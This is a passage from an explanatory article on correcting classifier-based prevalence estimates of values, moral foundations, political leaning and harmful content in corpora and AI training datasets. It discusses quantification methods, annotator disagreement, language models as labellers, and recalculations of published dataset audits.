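Suppose the value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 4% of news sentences, a difference of 10 points. With these error rates, the classifier labels 14.7% and 4.3% of them positive, a difference of 10.3 points. The difference would have shrunk if the error rates had been the same in both genres, but the extra false positives in manifestos make up for this. ACC divides the 10.3 points by a J of about 0.42, calculated from both genres together, and gets 25 points.

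For other values too, the more a value was concentrated in manifestos, the more often the classifier applied it there by mistake. This is probably because a manifesto full of appeals to equality also contains many neutral sentences about the same subjects, which a classifier can easily mistake for appeals. The good result for matched thresholds is therefore partly luck, because it depended on two errors cancelling each other, which they might not do in another corpus.

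Measuring the error rates separately in each genre removed the bias, with a slope of 0.97. But the rates were so imprecise that this version of ACC found none of the 9 significant differences, while counts with matched thresholds found 7.

### Differences between languages

Yeste and Rosso also compared each pair of source languages on each value, which gives 684 differences. They call the 126 that are significant in the experts' labels the clear differences. Here the errors did not cancel, and every way of counting labels or averaging probabilities made the differences too small.

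One remedy is to measure the shrinkage itself. The slope correction calculates the attenuation slope on the validation documents, where the experts' labels show the right answer, and then uses it to stretch the differences in the new corpus:

corrected share = corpus share + (group's count − corpus share) / slope

In the earlier example, where counting turned shares of 14% and 6% into 11.3% and 7.7%, the slope was 0.45. The correction moves the counts to 13.5% and 5.5%, which restores the 8-point difference without changing their average. ACC would also divide by 0.45 here. The two corrections differ when error rates vary between groups, because the slope reflects that variation and ACC's divisor, J, doesn't. For manifestos and news, the validation slope was 0.92, so the correction rightly changed very little.

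For languages, the slope correction raised the test slope from 0.58 to 0.90 and reduced the average error of the clear differences from 2.25 to 1.83 points. But it amplified the noise in the small differences, so the average error over all 684 differences rose from 1.29 to 1.54 points.

A slope only suits the kind of comparison it was estimated from. Yeste and Rosso left out each language in turn and used the slope from the other eight to correct the differences. The corrected differences were about the right size overall, with a slope of 0.98, but the slopes for individual languages ranged from 0.53 for French to 1.57 for Hebrew. Using the slope for languages to correct the differences between manifestos and news made those differences about 50% too large.

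Yeste and Rosso got the best results with two methods that used annotated documents from every language. One applied prediction-powered inference (PPI) to the calibrated averages within each language. The other fitted a separate calibration curve for each language and averaged the resulting probabilities.

| Method | Average error, all language differences (points) | Clear differences found |
|---|---|---|
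| Count, prevalence-matched thresholds | 1.29 | 49% |
| Slope correction | 1.54 | 50% |
| ACC, prevalence-matched thresholds | 3.02 | 37% |
| Annotated documents alone | 1.34 | 74% |
| PPI, calibrated probabilities | 0.94 | 86% |
| Separate calibration for each language | 0.90 | 86% |

Both methods also reduced the average error in a language's total from 16.5% to about 4%. They did better than using the annotated documents alone, so even a classifier with a macro-F1 of about 0.3 adds useful information.

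These results used all 523 validation documents, about 58 documents and 1,650 sentences per language. With about 22 documents per language, PPI found 60% of the clear differences and counts found 51%. With about 6 documents per language, PPI did worse than counts. The slope stayed near 0.6 even when Yeste and Rosso estimated it from 25 documents in total, so they suggest the slope correction for studies with very few annotated documents.

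### How far these results apply

All of these figures come from one corpus of news and manifestos, which contains no conversations or model-written answers. Eight of the nine languages appear only in machine translation. The test set has just 56 manifestos, so the slopes for manifestos and news are uncertain.

The annotated documents also came from the same collection as the documents being measured. PPI needs this, but not every auditor can arrange it. Yeste and Rosso came closest to testing a new kind of text when they left out a language while setting the matched thresholds. The total for that language was then off by 18.5% on average.

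They also did not test comparisons within one genre, such as between two newspapers or two parties. The error rates might be more similar there, which would make ACC safer, but an auditor would need labels from both sources to check this.

### What the reference labels are worth

An estimate in this test counts as accurate if it matches the experts' labels, but the experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.486, well below 0.667, a common minimum. Alpha ranged from 0.340 for the German team to 0.680 for the Greek team.

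Alpha also leaves out disagreement over whether a passage expresses a value at all, which matters a great deal for prevalence. The *ValuesML* team calculated alpha only for passages that two annotators had both marked, with at least half the words in common, so it measures only whether they chose the same value. Curators settled both kinds of disagreement afterwards. Agreement could not be measured for the 12% of texts that had only one annotator.

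Each language had its own team of annotators, and the teams seem to have differed in how readily they marked any value. Only 30% of the French and English sentences carry a value, compared with 86% of the Hebrew ones. Some of that gap may come from the texts, but the two causes can't be separated. PPI and separate calibration learn a team's habits from its annotated documents, which may explain part of their success with languages. Yeste and Rosso reached the same conclusions when they instead compared each value's share of all mentions, which removes the effect of the overall marking rate. The comparison of manifestos with news is safer, because the same team labelled both genres in each language, and the differences had almost the same ranking within languages as overall.

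The curators also dropped most secondary values. If a sentence about hiring more police officers appeals mainly to societal security and slightly to obeying rules, the data may keep only the security label. If a classifier assigns both labels, the second then counts as a false positive. Yeste and Rosso note that this may explain some of the overcounting at low thresholds.

For some texts there may be no single right label. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people in the United States rate the values in 5,211 posts from X, with about six people rating each post. One post said that not every disability is visible. All its raters found concern for others in it and none found tradition, but they disagreed about humility, since some took the post as a reminder not to judge people too quickly.

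Agreement was low across the whole dataset. Epstein and colleagues then trained a model to predict each person's ratings from a few of their earlier ones, and its predictions matched that person's ratings better than other people's ratings did. So some of the disagreement comes from consistent differences between people, not only from carelessness. An auditor who reports one prevalence for humility is choosing whose reading to count, even if only because those annotators were available.

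Disagreement between people also limits how well any classifier can score. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose giving a language model's instructions to two people who had no part in making the reference labels. If these people also depart from the reference, some of the model's errors probably come from the ambiguity of the task. They estimate that part as

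errors due to the task = model's error rate × people's error rate / (people's error rate + model's error rate)

If the model differs from the reference on 30% of texts and the people on 20%, the formula attributes 12 of the model's 30 points to the task. The formula is rough because when the model and the people make equally many errors, it attributes only half of the model's errors to the task, although all of them could come from the task. Xu and colleagues tested the method on labels for educational data, not values. They warn that pushing a model to agree with the reference beyond the limit set by ambiguity can teach it the annotators' noise and personal biases.

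### Language models as labellers

Yeste and Rosso also counted labels from Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model from 2024. When they gave it labelled examples in the prompt, its count of value mentions was 86% too high. A preliminary step that checked whether a sentence expressed any value reduced this to 61%. After they trained the model on the corpus, its count was 54% too low. None of these versions gave a total within sampling error for any value, and no correction made their estimates of the differences between manifestos and news as accurate as those from the DeBERTa classifier's counts.

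Gemma also reversed a difference between manifestos and news when prompted with examples and the preliminary check. The experts found Stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty, in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, while Gemma found it in 1.7% of manifesto sentences and 4.9% of news sentences. No version of the DeBERTa classifier produced a significant difference in the wrong direction.

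Larger models are not necessarily better at this task. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested models with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters on the same corpus, giving them short definitions of the values but no labelled examples. The largest model did not reliably beat the others. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.17 to 0.24, compared with up to 0.31 for a trained DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters. They describe these scores as a floor, since examples or training could raise them. They did not check the models' counts.

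Newer models do well on an easier task. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models which of Schwartz's ten original values was the main one in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, with 100 texts for each value. Two other language models had chosen the reference values, and the researchers kept only texts on which those two agreed, which removed many ambiguous ones. Every text also had a value, whereas about half the ValueEval'24 sentences have none. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, chose the reference value 86% of the time, and 20 of the models averaged 68%.

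Even so, the counts were wrong for some values. Universalism should have made up 10% of the answers, but the 20 models chose it for only 5.8%. They labelled 30% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence, the value of caring for people close to oneself, and made the opposite mistake only 3% of the time. An audit using these labels could therefore count a demand for equal access as a story about charity. Universalism and Benevolence together made up 18.2% of the answers, close to the correct 20%, so an auditor could avoid most of this error by reporting them as one category.

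The rate of such errors depends on the model. One coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, labelled 80% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models from the same family were no more similar in which values they confused than models from different families, so an auditor can't assume that a new version of a model has the same error rates as the previous one.

Two models can also agree on most labels and still give very different shares. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and language models to write the moral of the same stories, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash label the morals with the ten values. The two labellers agreed on 85% of the yes-or-no decisions and ranked the values similarly. But GPT-4o assigned no value to 35.9% of the human-written morals, compared with 4.8% for Gemini.

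The choice of labeller also changes the size of the gap between human and machine writing. GPT-4o found no value in 2.6% of the model-written morals, 33 points lower than in the human-written ones. By Gemini's labels, the gap was less than 5 points. Both labellers found values more often in the model-written morals, but Wu and Piper had no human labels to show which labeller was closer to the truth.

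Model labellers agree fairly well with people in some setups. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a labeller built from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62 with human annotators on 240 examples. Kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Two people reached 0.75 with each other when deciding which values were present. But kappa, like accuracy, doesn't show whether the errors lean towards false positives or misses, so an auditor can't use it to work out how far off the count is. None of these studies tested how well the strongest models of late 2026 count values.

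### Labels that change with the model's caution

Developers train models to avoid offensive or one-sided answers, which may affect how the models label sensitive texts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested this on tweets with three open 7-billion-parameter models. Of the tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it, but the models labelled only 27.9% to 43.9% as opposed and too many as neutral.

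In the hate speech data, 43% of the tweets were hateful, but Mistral estimated 75% and Qwen 71%. A third model, Zephyr, estimated exactly 43%, although it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. These errors have opposite effects on the estimate, and at that prevalence they happened to cancel. In a collection where 5% of tweets were hateful, the same error rates would give an estimate of about 26%.

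Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Asking Mistral to keep safety and fairness in mind lowered its estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%. Letting it reason before answering raised the estimate to 53.9%, which was still almost 14 points too low. Kotte points out that the three models differ in many ways, so the results don't prove that safety training caused the errors.

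### Whether models miss values or people do

Results on moral foundations depend heavily on the reference. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) compared language models with a trained DeBERTa model on about 35,000 tweets and 18,000 Reddit comments, and concluded that language models miss much of the moral content that people find.

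But high miss rates don't always produce low counts. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better language models in the test. Dividing its recall by its precision gives the ratio of its count to the annotators' count.

| Foundation | Reddit: missed | Reddit: error in count | Twitter: missed | Twitter: error in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | +23% | 25% | +23% |
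| Fairness | 49% | −4% | 32% | +4% |
| Authority | 57% | +3% | 58% | −29% |
| Loyalty | 54% | +31% | 68% | −48% |
| Sanctity | 70% | −14% | 65% | −32% |

The model missed more than half of the loyalty texts in both collections, yet it overcounted loyalty on Reddit and undercounted it on Twitter. The published error rates imply that the annotators found loyalty in about 30% of the tweets and 11% of the Reddit comments. The model's labels give about 16% and 14%, which shrinks the gap between the two collections from almost 20 points to about 2.

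The reference labels in this study were generous, counting a text as positive if any annotator had marked it. Suppose each of four annotators has a 20% chance of marking a borderline text. There is a 59% chance that at least one of them marks it, but under a 3% chance that at least three do. A model that leaves such texts unlabelled therefore has a high miss rate when one mark is enough, and almost none when three are required.

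Later in 2025, the same researchers found that people miss more moral content than language models do, the opposite of their earlier conclusion. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) reused both collections and added news text, for a total of more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people. It used a statistical model to estimate how reliable each annotator is and how likely each text is to express a foundation, rather than taking any single annotation as the truth. By this standard, people missed 52.7% of the moral content on average, and language models missed 19.4%. The models had more false positives, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people.

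For loyalty on Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4's miss rate was 54% under the old rule and 9% under the new one. The model and the comments were the same, so the change in reference probably explains most of the drop, although the prompts may have differed.

The new standard is also open to question. Skórski and Landowska added the language model to the pool as one more annotator, so its own labels helped determine what counted as true. They also asked an outside expert to review texts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert usually sided with the model. But a review by one expert of texts selected for that gap can't show how often people miss moral content in general. In one of their examples, a commenter asks whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No annotator marked any moral content in it, but Claude marked care, fairness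 and authority. Whether the annotators missed something or Claude gave a false positive depends on how much a labeller should infer.

### Correcting towards imperfect labels

ACC, PPI and the other corrections treat the human labels as correct, so they move an estimate towards the share those annotators would have found if they had labelled the whole corpus, even if the annotators make mistakes.

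Suppose half the texts in a corpus contain moral content, and people and language models label it with the average error rates from *Beyond Human Judgment*. A language model would label 48% of the texts as moral, and a single annotator would label 29%. Correcting the model's count with that annotator's labels moves the estimate from 48% to 29%, much further from the true 50%. If only 10% of the texts had moral content, the same correction would improve the estimate from 23% to 14%. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 29% or 14%.

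Annotators' errors shrink differences between corpora, just as a classifier's do. The true difference between these two corpora is 40 points, but the corrected estimates differ by only 15. If a different team labels each corpus, the estimated difference can also be too large or have the wrong sign. An auditor can guard against this by having the same people label texts from both corpora in one mixed batch, without telling them which corpus each text came from. Giving some of the texts to several people also shows how much they disagree about whether a value is present at all, which the published alpha for *ValuesML* leaves out.

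## Audits of preference, fine-tuning and pretraining data

In their early audit of preference data, Obi and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model often adapted for classification, on 6,501 hand-labelled texts. All the texts came from hh-rlhf, a collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose the better of two assistant replies. The team then ran the trained model over all of hh-rlhf and two other datasets. OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons contains questions with researched answers, and Alpaca GPT-4 pairs instructions with answers written by GPT-4.

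| Category | hh-rlhf, labelled by hand | hh-rlhf, chosen, counted | hh-rlhf, rejected, counted | WebGPT, counted | Alpaca, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Justice and rights | 3.12% | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| Other four (by subtraction) | 29.2% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 16.1% | 6.8% |

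Obi and colleagues conclude that the two information categories dominate all three datasets and that justice is the rarest. For hh-rlhf, the hand labels alone support this conclusion. The calculations that follow use only figures from their paper, but are not theirs.

### Two shares for the same conversations

The first three columns of figures all describe hh-rlhf, so they should roughly agree, but they don't for justice or information seeking. The hand-labelled share for justice has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.5%, far above the counted share of 1.76%. The counted share for information seeking is about five percentage points below the hand-labelled share, a gap of more than eight standard errors.

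One possible explanation is that the annotated texts were not typical of hh-rlhf, but the paper's datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, describes them as a random sample of the larger dataset. If that is right, the sample had already given a better estimate for hh-rlhf, 3.12%, than the classifier's count of 338,704 texts.

The classifier's test score makes the gap harder to explain. Justice had the highest F1 of the seven categories, at 0.883. But if the true share is 3.12% and the classifier labels only 1.76% of texts as justice, it finds at most 56% of the justice texts, even if all its justice labels are correct, so its F1 for justice can't exceed 0.72. At the lower end of the sample's interval, 2.7%, the limit is only 0.79.

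So the random sample, the test score and the count can't all describe hh-rlhf accurately, and the published figures don't show why they disagree. Chance may account for part of the discrepancy, because the test set was a fifth of the annotated texts and would have held only about 41 justice texts. The sample may also have contained more justice texts than a random draw would, or the classifier may have done worse on the full dataset than on its test set.

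The paper and its appendix give only an F1 for each category, not the confusion matrix, and F1 doesn't determine the error rates precisely enough for ACC. At a prevalence of 3.12%, an F1 of 0.883 could mean a tpr of 0.79 with no false positives, or a tpr of 1 with an fpr of 0.85%. For Alpaca's count of 0.17%, ACC gives a prevalence of 0.22% with the first pair of rates and a negative number with the second. Obi and colleagues say they released both the annotated texts and the classified datasets. An auditor could rebuild the matrix by matching the two and leaving out the texts used for training.

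They also checked 500 of the classifier's labels by hand and found 84% correct. This is a useful check on the labels as a whole, but it provides little evidence about rare categories. If the 500 were drawn at random from all three datasets, only about seven would have been labeled as justice.

### What class weights do to a count

Obi and colleagues had almost 12 times as many texts about information seeking as about justice. They gave errors on rare categories more weight during training so that those categories would have enough influence on the classifier. The usual weights are inversely proportional to a category's frequency, so a mistake on a justice text would count as much as almost 12 mistakes on information-seeking texts. The classifier would then be trained as if all seven categories were equally common.

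This changes the labels of ambiguous texts. Suppose a text has a 10% chance of being about justice and a 90% chance of being about information seeking. Multiplying the 1-to-9 odds of justice by 12 makes justice the more likely label. This can be useful for finding as many justice texts as possible, but it adds false positives to an estimate of how many there are.

Obi and colleagues also used weighted sampling to choose the texts for each training batch. If they again used inverse frequencies, the two adjustments multiply, and the classifier learned as if about 34% of texts were about justice and 3% about information seeking. An auditor would have to recalibrate this classifier's probabilities before averaging them.

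Weighting should therefore raise the counts of rare categories and lower those of common ones. This fits the low count for information seeking and the high total for the four middle categories. It doesn't fit justice, the rarest and most heavily weighted category, whose count was 44% below the hand-labelled share. Something else must have outweighed the effect there, which is another reason to suspect either the sample or the test score.

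### Eight texts in WebGPT

WebGPT Comparisons has 19,578 texts in this audit, so justice's 0.04% share is about eight texts. Its 0.17% share in Alpaca is about 88. Based on these counts, justice appears to be four times as common in Alpaca and more than 40 times as common in hh-rlhf, compared with WebGPT.

Nobody labelled a sample from either dataset to measure the classifier's errors on it. The justice examples in hh-rlhf include the exchange about buying a slave and a user asking why it is wrong to hit a dog. A classifier trained on such exchanges may not recognise justice in a sober answer about voting rights. If all eight justice labels in WebGPT were correct but the classifier found only a tenth of the justice texts, there would be 80 such texts, or 0.4% of the dataset. All eight labels could also be false positives.

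A modest amount of labelling would settle the comparison between WebGPT and hh-rlhf, where the gap is larger. If an auditor read 600 random WebGPT texts and found none about justice, the 95% upper limit on the share of such texts would be about 0.5%, well below the 3.12% in hh-rlhf. Comparing WebGPT with Alpaca would take far more labelling, since both shares may be a small fraction of one percent.

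The split between the two information categories is also doubtful outside hh-rlhf. The guidelines separate them by urgency and purpose. For example, someone who needs a flu shot is seeking information, while someone who asks which branch of the military is largest is seeking knowledge. The classifier may have learned to tell them apart partly by style, which differs between datasets. Their combined share is more reliable, because confusing one category with the other doesn't change the total. This share is 68% in the hand-labelled sample and, based on the counts, 84% in WebGPT and 93% in Alpaca.

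Obi and colleagues advise against treating the predictions as absolute and suggest using them to guide better curation. The counts are reasonable for that purpose. For example, an auditor looking for justice texts in WebGPT could start with those eight.

### Chosen and rejected answers

The counted shares for chosen and rejected texts in hh-rlhf are nearly identical. The largest published difference, for wisdom and knowledge, is 0.13 percentage points, or about 220 of 169,352 texts.

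The classifier received at most 128 tokens of each text, roughly the first 95 words if the software cut off the end, as it does by default. In hh-rlhf, the two texts in a pair share the whole conversation up to the last reply. When that shared part is longer than 128 tokens, the classifier gets the same input twice and gives both texts the same label. Matching labels in these pairs therefore don't show that the people who chose between the replies had no preference among values.

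If this happened in 60% of pairs, and the true difference was one point in every kind of pair, the counts would differ by at most 0.4 points. The problem is milder in shorter conversations, where the classifier sees the user's words in both texts and perhaps only the start of each reply. Labelling the question and answer together has a similar effect even without a length limit, because a value in the question counts equally on both sides.

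The real difference may still be small, as it mostly was for the stances that Bhatia and colleagues compared. An auditor could check whether it is small for values by running the classifier on the last reply alone. RoBERTa can read 512 tokens, so the auditor would have to truncate few replies.

### Political leaning in pretraining data

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured political leaning instead of values, and covered much larger datasets. The 2026 revision includes the data for OLMo 3, an open model with public datasets for every stage of training. It also includes RefinedWeb and The Pile, which other developers used to pretrain the Falcon 2 and Pythia models.

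The researchers excluded the code and mathematics parts of the large datasets, drew uniform random samples from the rest, and removed documents not in English. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covers both balanced political texts and texts with no political content.

| Dataset | Left | Right | Left-right ratio (95% interval) |
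|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, later pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| OLMo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

They measured the classifier's errors on 2,923 news articles that people had rated for political slant. The classifier labelled 86% of the neutral articles correctly, so it gave the other 14% a political label. The corrections below are again recalculations from published figures, not results from the paper.

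If the classifier made the same errors on Dolma 3, at least 14% of its neutral documents would have a political label. But only 6% of all documents in Dolma 3 do. From the published precision and recall, the classifier labelled about 70% of the left- and right-leaning news articles as political, so ACC gives

(6% − 14%) / (0.70 − 0.14) = −14%

The error comes from the borrowed rates. Only 6% of Dolma 3 documents are labeled political, so the false positive rate there can't be above about 6%, even if every one of those labels is wrong.

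The likely reason is that the neutral texts are of different kinds. A neutral news article is often about politics, so it contains party names and disputed policies that can mislead the classifier. Most neutral documents in training data are unrelated to politics. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 of them by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic. A group on government and elections made up about 2%.

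ACC's assumption therefore fails for the neutral class. Most such failures are harder to notice. If the classifier had labeled 20% of Dolma 3 as political, ACC with the same rates would have produced a plausible estimate of 11%, which an auditor might have published.

The political share of Dolma 3 depends heavily on an fpr that nobody has measured:

| Assumed fpr on Dolma 3 | Recalculated political share, with a tpr of 0.70 |
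|---|---|
| 0% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 7.3% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on documents from Dolma. They had two people label 200 documents for their stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and converted the stances into political leanings. The classifier did better on these documents than on news, finding 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones. But they chose documents close to the eight issues and left neutral ones out of the test of leaning, so the test can't be used to estimate the false positive rate.

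Relabelling a few hundred of the documents that already have a political label would fill most of this gap. A random sample of 400 from the 28,456 such documents in Dolma 3 would be enough to estimate the classifier's precision to within about five percentage points.

The rule for combining the two models also raises the false positive rate. When one model labeled a document political and the other labeled it neutral, the rule kept the political label. Compared with either model alone, this raised recall for left-leaning news articles from about 0.50 to 0.59, but also raised the share of neutral articles labeled political from 9% or 10% to 14%. This made sense because a second classifier then examined the documents' stances and could filter out false positives, but the shares in the table come from before that step.

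The same uncertainty affects the finding that pretraining data contain more political text than post-training data (5.4% on average, compared with 2.5%). If the true share were 2% in every dataset and the tpr were 0.70, an fpr of 4.1% on the pretraining data and 1.1% on the post-training data would produce both averages. There's no reason to believe those two rates, but the news articles can't rule them out.

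### How errors move the left-right ratio

Ceron and colleagues point out that their classifier misses a larger share of left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the true share of left-leaning text may be higher than they report. If we ignore false positives, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is the reported ratio multiplied by the recall for right-leaning documents and divided by the recall for left-leaning ones. For Dolma 3, this raises the reported ratio of 1.77 to 2.25 using recall measured on news, or to 1.94 using recall measured on the Dolma documents.

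Both figures fall outside the published interval of 1.73 to 1.82. Ceron and colleagues computed that interval by resampling documents while keeping the classifier's labels fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about the classifier's errors. The recalls on Dolma come from only 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents. Including that uncertainty gives an interval of about 1.7 to 2.2, roughly six times as wide.

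False positives can move the ratio in either direction, and they matter most where one side is rare. This table shows the left-right ratio after removing some hypothetical false positives, without any correction for recall:

| Neutral documents with a political label, as a share of all documents | Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.2% labelled left, 0.2% labelled right | 1.8 | 12.9 |
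| 1% labelled left, none labelled right | 1.3 | 3.5 |

The fine-tuning data have only 523 documents with a right-leaning label, so a small number of mistakes can double or halve the ratio. It is also less clear what counts as a mistake in these data. Some common topics in the politically labelled documents have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "respect" and "assistant". These documents may be replies in which an assistant declines to joke about a group of people. The classifier's instructions were to look for partisan language and support for social justice, so it might label such a reply as left-leaning. Some readers would agree with that label, but others would consider the reply ordinary politeness.

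Ceron and colleagues also checked the direction of the imbalance by looking at which news outlets the documents came from. Documents from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of Dolma 3, compared with 0.20% from right-leaning ones. Left-leaning outlets also had the larger share in RefinedWeb and Dolmino 3. For this check, they resampled whole websites rather than single documents.

This check is good evidence that left-leaning news is more common in these three datasets, because an outlet's slant doesn't depend on how the language models classify an article. It is weaker evidence about the size of the imbalance, because the list of outlets had 74 on the left and 20 on the right, and news is only part of the data. The check also wasn't fully independent of the classifier, since it covered only documents the classifier had already labeled left or right.

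Their other main result depends less on the totals. For each of the eight policy issues, they compared the balance of support and opposition in the training documents with the stance the trained model expressed, and found an average correlation of 0.88. If classification errors shrank all eight balances by the same proportion, the correlation wouldn't change. Errors that differ between issues could change it, and the stance classifier's precision ranged from 0.69 for law and order to 0.86 for migration. With only eight issues per comparison, one or two badly measured issues can noticeably change the correlation.

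### Counting values by extraction

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) counted values to build training sets rather than to audit datasets. They combined four preference datasets, including hh-rlhf and UltraFeedback, and had a Mistral model list the values each reply expressed. For each of 15 values, they then collected the pairs in which only one reply expressed it.

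They also had people check 100 of the chosen replies for each value, with three annotators per reply. A label counted as correct if at least one annotator saw the value. Multiplying each count by this precision changes the picture considerably:

| Value | Chosen replies counted | Precision | Recalculated number of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 31,157 | 38% | 11,800 |
| Creativity | 15,570 | 73% | 11,400 |
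| Honesty | 14,286 | 84% | 12,000 |
| Curiosity | 7,306 | 54% | 3,900 |
| Legality | 4,439 | 94% | 4,200 |

In the raw counts, empathy is twice as common as creativity or honesty, but after the correction the three are about equal. Legality, which had far fewer labels than curiosity, is now slightly more common.

Arora and colleagues didn't measure how many replies with a value the model missed, so the true numbers could be higher than these corrected figures by an unknown amount that differs between values. They suggest that precision is low for empathy because people expect an assistant to sound empathetic, so annotators may mark empathy only when a reply goes beyond the usual. If so, the model and the annotators are using different definitions, and the choice between 31,157 and the corrected 11,800 depends on which definition the auditor wants.

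The difference between chosen and rejected replies may also reflect classifier errors. The model found empathy only in the rejected reply in 35,352 pairs, 13% more than the number where it found empathy only in the chosen reply. People checked only chosen replies. If precision on rejected replies were 33% instead of 38%, the difference would disappear, and 100 replies are too few to tell those rates apart. The result for violence is more solid, with 407 rejected and 230 chosen replies and a precision of 99%, though that precision was also measured only on chosen replies.

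### Harmful content in web data

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) examined a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, three web collections used for pretraining. They separated toxic pages, such as guides to buying drugs, from "topical" ones, such as articles on drug policy, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. They report that 2.1% to 4.1% of these collections is toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% is topical.

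Their main labelling tool was a long prompt for GPT-4o. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, it identified toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. If no page was toxic in more than one category, about a third of those pages were toxic and the false positive rate was about 6%. That is higher than the total toxic share of any of the three corpora, so ACC would again give a negative prevalence.

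The way Mendu and colleagues chose the test pages suggests a correction. They first used a broader prompt to select any page that might touch on a harmful subject. This kept about 5% of a million pages, and they drew most of the test pages from those. The 6% false positive rate therefore describes borderline pages. If the tool made no false positives on the other 95%, false positives would make up at most 0.3% of the corpus. Subtracting them and dividing by the recall gives a toxic share of about 2.3% to 4.8%, close to the published range.

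This recalculation depends on an assumption about the other 95% of pages, and a false positive rate of only 1% there would cut the lowest estimate by more than half. Still, it shows that an auditor can make better use of error rates measured elsewhere by dividing the corpus into kinds of text and applying each rate only to the kind on which it was measured. Labeling a few hundred of the pages the first prompt rejected would replace the assumption with a measurement.

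*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes that developers publish a "data safety report card" with each pretraining dataset, showing the distribution of safety scores in a sample of the data and how often harmful phrases occur per million tokens. Counting phrases doesn't require a classifier, but it still produces misses and false positives, such as when a harmful phrase appears in a warning. The paper also finds that rephrasing the data makes harmful phrases less frequent, though some of that drop could come from the same harmful ideas being expressed in different words.

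*Where do LLM values come from* measures values in the OLMo 3 post-training data without counting texts. It represents each value as a direction in a model's internal activity, then measures how far the data point in that direction on average, to predict how training will change the model's values. The scores only rank values against each other, and the paper warns against reading any one of them in isolation, so they can't show what share of texts expresses a value.

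None of these audits appears to correct its published shares for the classifier's errors. Corrected audits of values, morality or harmful content in training data may exist, but they are hard to find. Most of the audits above paid people to label texts, so whether the shares could be corrected often depended on which texts were labelled and which error rates were published.

### A corrected audit of one value in two datasets

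Suppose an auditor wants to know whether fairness is more common in the assistant replies of dataset A or dataset B.

1. Write down what counts as expressing fairness, and use the same unit in both datasets, such as the last reply in each conversation. Decide how small a difference would matter, and work out the number of labels from that.
2. Choose the classifier, prompt and threshold on a separate pilot sample. Then run the classifier over both datasets, making sure that it reads the whole reply.
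3. Draw texts at random from each dataset for labelling. If the value is rare, draw separately from the texts the classifier flags and the ones it doesn't, and record how many texts each group contains.
4. Mix the texts from both datasets into one batch and hide their source and the classifier's label. Have the same people label the whole batch, with some texts going to several of them.
5. In each dataset, multiply each group's share of the corpus by the share of its labelled texts that carry the value, and add the results. With a simple random sample, use prediction-powered inference instead.
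6. Subtract one estimate from the other, and compute an interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled texts. If several texts come from one document or conversation, resample them together.
7. Publish the raw counts, the corrected estimates and a confusion matrix for each dataset, along with the labels and the way the texts were drawn.

Here is an invented example with 1,500 labelled replies from each dataset:

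| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged by the classifier | 4% | 6% |
| Flagged replies that express fairness | 200 of 400 | 120 of 400 |
| Other replies that express fairness | 11 of 1,100 | 11 of 1,100 |
| Corrected prevalence | 2.96% | 2.74% |
| Classifier's tpr | 68% | 66% |
| Classifier's fpr | 2.1% | 4.3% |

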